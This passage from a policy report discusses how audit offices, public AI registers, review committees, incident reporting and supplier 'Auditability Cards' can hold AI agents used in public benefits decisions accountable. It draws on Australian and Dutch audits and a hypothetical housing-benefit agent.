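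A national or city audit office is independent of the bodies it examines. It can usually demand their documents, question their staff and publish what it finds. It can discover that hundreds of suspensions share the same defect, but it normally can't overturn a suspension, which is a matter for a tribunal. Its legal powers may not extend to a private Provider, so the contract should give the audit office the same access as the public body.

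In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office published an audit of how the Australian Taxation Office governed its use of AI. The audit office found the arrangements partly effective and made seven recommendations, all of which the tax office accepted. As of May 2024, the tax office was using 43 AI models it had built itself. For 74% of them, it had not completed the data ethics assessments that its own policy required.

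This audit examined how the tax office governed, built and monitored its models. It did not reassess taxpayers' cases, so it can't show how many decisions were wrong. The report came nine months after the count of models. A Provider may replace an agent's model several times in that period, so an auditor's opinion on HB-07 version 3 may arrive when the office is using version 6. Auditors can partly solve this by testing whether the office repeats its checks after each change, because that finding remains useful after the model is replaced.

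Other auditors have looked more closely at individual systems. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies against requirements it had already published. Six failed at least one basic requirement. The problems included weak control over performance, possible bias and the risk of unauthorised access. This kind of audit is closer to what HB-07 would need, although the Dutch algorithms did not choose their own steps as agents do.

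No audit office is known to have published an audit of an AI agent's actions in 2025 or 2026. The tax-office audit and the Dutch audit show that auditors can examine automated systems, but there is no public example of an auditor reconstructing an agent's run or tracing its delegated authority.

Such an audit would be affordable. Auditors could draw 299 suspensions at random from the 12,000 that the payment system lists for the year. For each one, they would look for the approval in the officer's login records, check the tokens that passed authority from the office to PX-3, and have a benefits specialist decide the claim afresh. At half an hour per claim, this would take about 150 hours, or four weeks for one person. People who can verify signatures and rerun the agent are scarce, but a national audit office could employ a few and lend them to cities.

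### Registers, committees and incident reports

A public register of AI systems lets tenants, journalists and auditors learn that a system exists, but only if offices fill it in. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the national algorithm register. By January 2025 British departments had published just 33 records under a national transparency standard that was mandatory for central government. Auditors can compare a register with invoices and network traffic, as the city did with its internal list of agents, and publish the number of systems missing from it.

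Even a complete register shows little about individual decisions. An entry for HB-07 might state that an officer approves every suspension, which would be true even if the officer approved each one within seconds. The entry would be more informative if it included results, such as the number of suspensions proposed, the share officers rejected and the share that tribunals overturned.

Independent review committees can question a project before it affects anyone. Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, opposed it. The council's role was only advisory, so its objection didn't stop the city from piloting the system on real applications. The pilot revealed new bias, which led the city to abandon the project in 2023.

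A committee for the housing office would therefore need a way to ensure that testing happens. It could have the right to choose some of the test claims, see the results before launch and require the office to answer publicly if it overruled the committee. Members who have claimed benefits might think of cases engineers would miss, such as a tenant who is paid in cash or shares a bank account. But a committee that meets four times a year can't review 48 suspensions a day, so it should concentrate on the rules, the tests and major changes.

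Incident reporting connects failures that look unrelated. Suppose a faulty update causes an agent to wrongly suspend payments to 60 tenants across a city. Each tenant complains separately, and five officers restore the payments without noticing a pattern. If the officers recorded the agent's version number with every correction, a weekly count would show that one version caused all 60 suspensions. Offices that use the same provider could then warn each other.

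The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so some wrongful suspensions might qualify. A public body should set a lower threshold for its own reports and include actions that a safeguard blocked, since these show what the agent attempted. The reports could include measures that Canada's guide suggests: how long it took to pause the agent, how long it took to fix the problem, and how many cases the problem affected.

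A low number of reported errors is ambiguous, because an office that never looks for errors will have none to report. An office that plants wrong recommendations to test its officers will find more failures than one that doesn't, and may look worse in a published ranking. Offices should therefore report how they searched for errors as well as how many they found.

### The Auditability Card in a tender

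The Auditability Card, the one-page disclosure proposed by Nian and colleagues, could help a public body compare agents before buying one. Two suppliers may both promise "full logging" in a tender, but their cards might show that one supplier's log identifies only the program that carried out an action, while the other's can be used to trace the action back to the officer who set the task.

The card is still a proposal, and no government is known to require it. The people who know most about a system also want to sell it, so their answers may be too favourable. A single page also can't describe every configuration. For example, a supplier might truthfully report that its product signs its logs, even though the cheaper version the city bought has signing switched off.

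An office could deal with both problems by making the card part of the contract and testing it. During the pilot, an officer picks one suspension at random, and the supplier has a day to produce the evidence for each answer. If the supplier promised the approver's identity on the card but can't produce it, the office finds the gap before it depends on the agent. The office should repeat the test on the live system with claims the supplier doesn't know in advance.

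### Paperwork or real checks

Cards, registers and supplier statements can give officials something to complete instead of something to check, and a complete document can still be wrong. A register entry and a named owner would not have made the Robodebt debts lawful. Paperwork also takes time from people who might otherwise be reading claims. An officer who spends two days a month on reports uses 16 hours, enough to review almost 100 suspensions at ten minutes each.

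Auditors can reply that without a stated standard they can only offer an opinion. The Australian tax office had committed itself to making ethics assessments of its models, so auditors could report that 74% of the models lacked a completed one. The Dutch auditors could fail six algorithms because they had already published their requirements. Without these standards, each audited body could have answered that its own practice was adequate.

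The reply justifies having a standard, but not every document that offices produce to satisfy it. A document is useful to an auditor if it contains a claim that somebody could show to be false. An auditor with the list of leavers and the payment records could check "No agent acts after its owner has left" in an afternoon, but no test could disprove "The office is committed to responsible AI". An office short of time should drop documents that contain no testable claims and use the time saved to test the claims in the rest.
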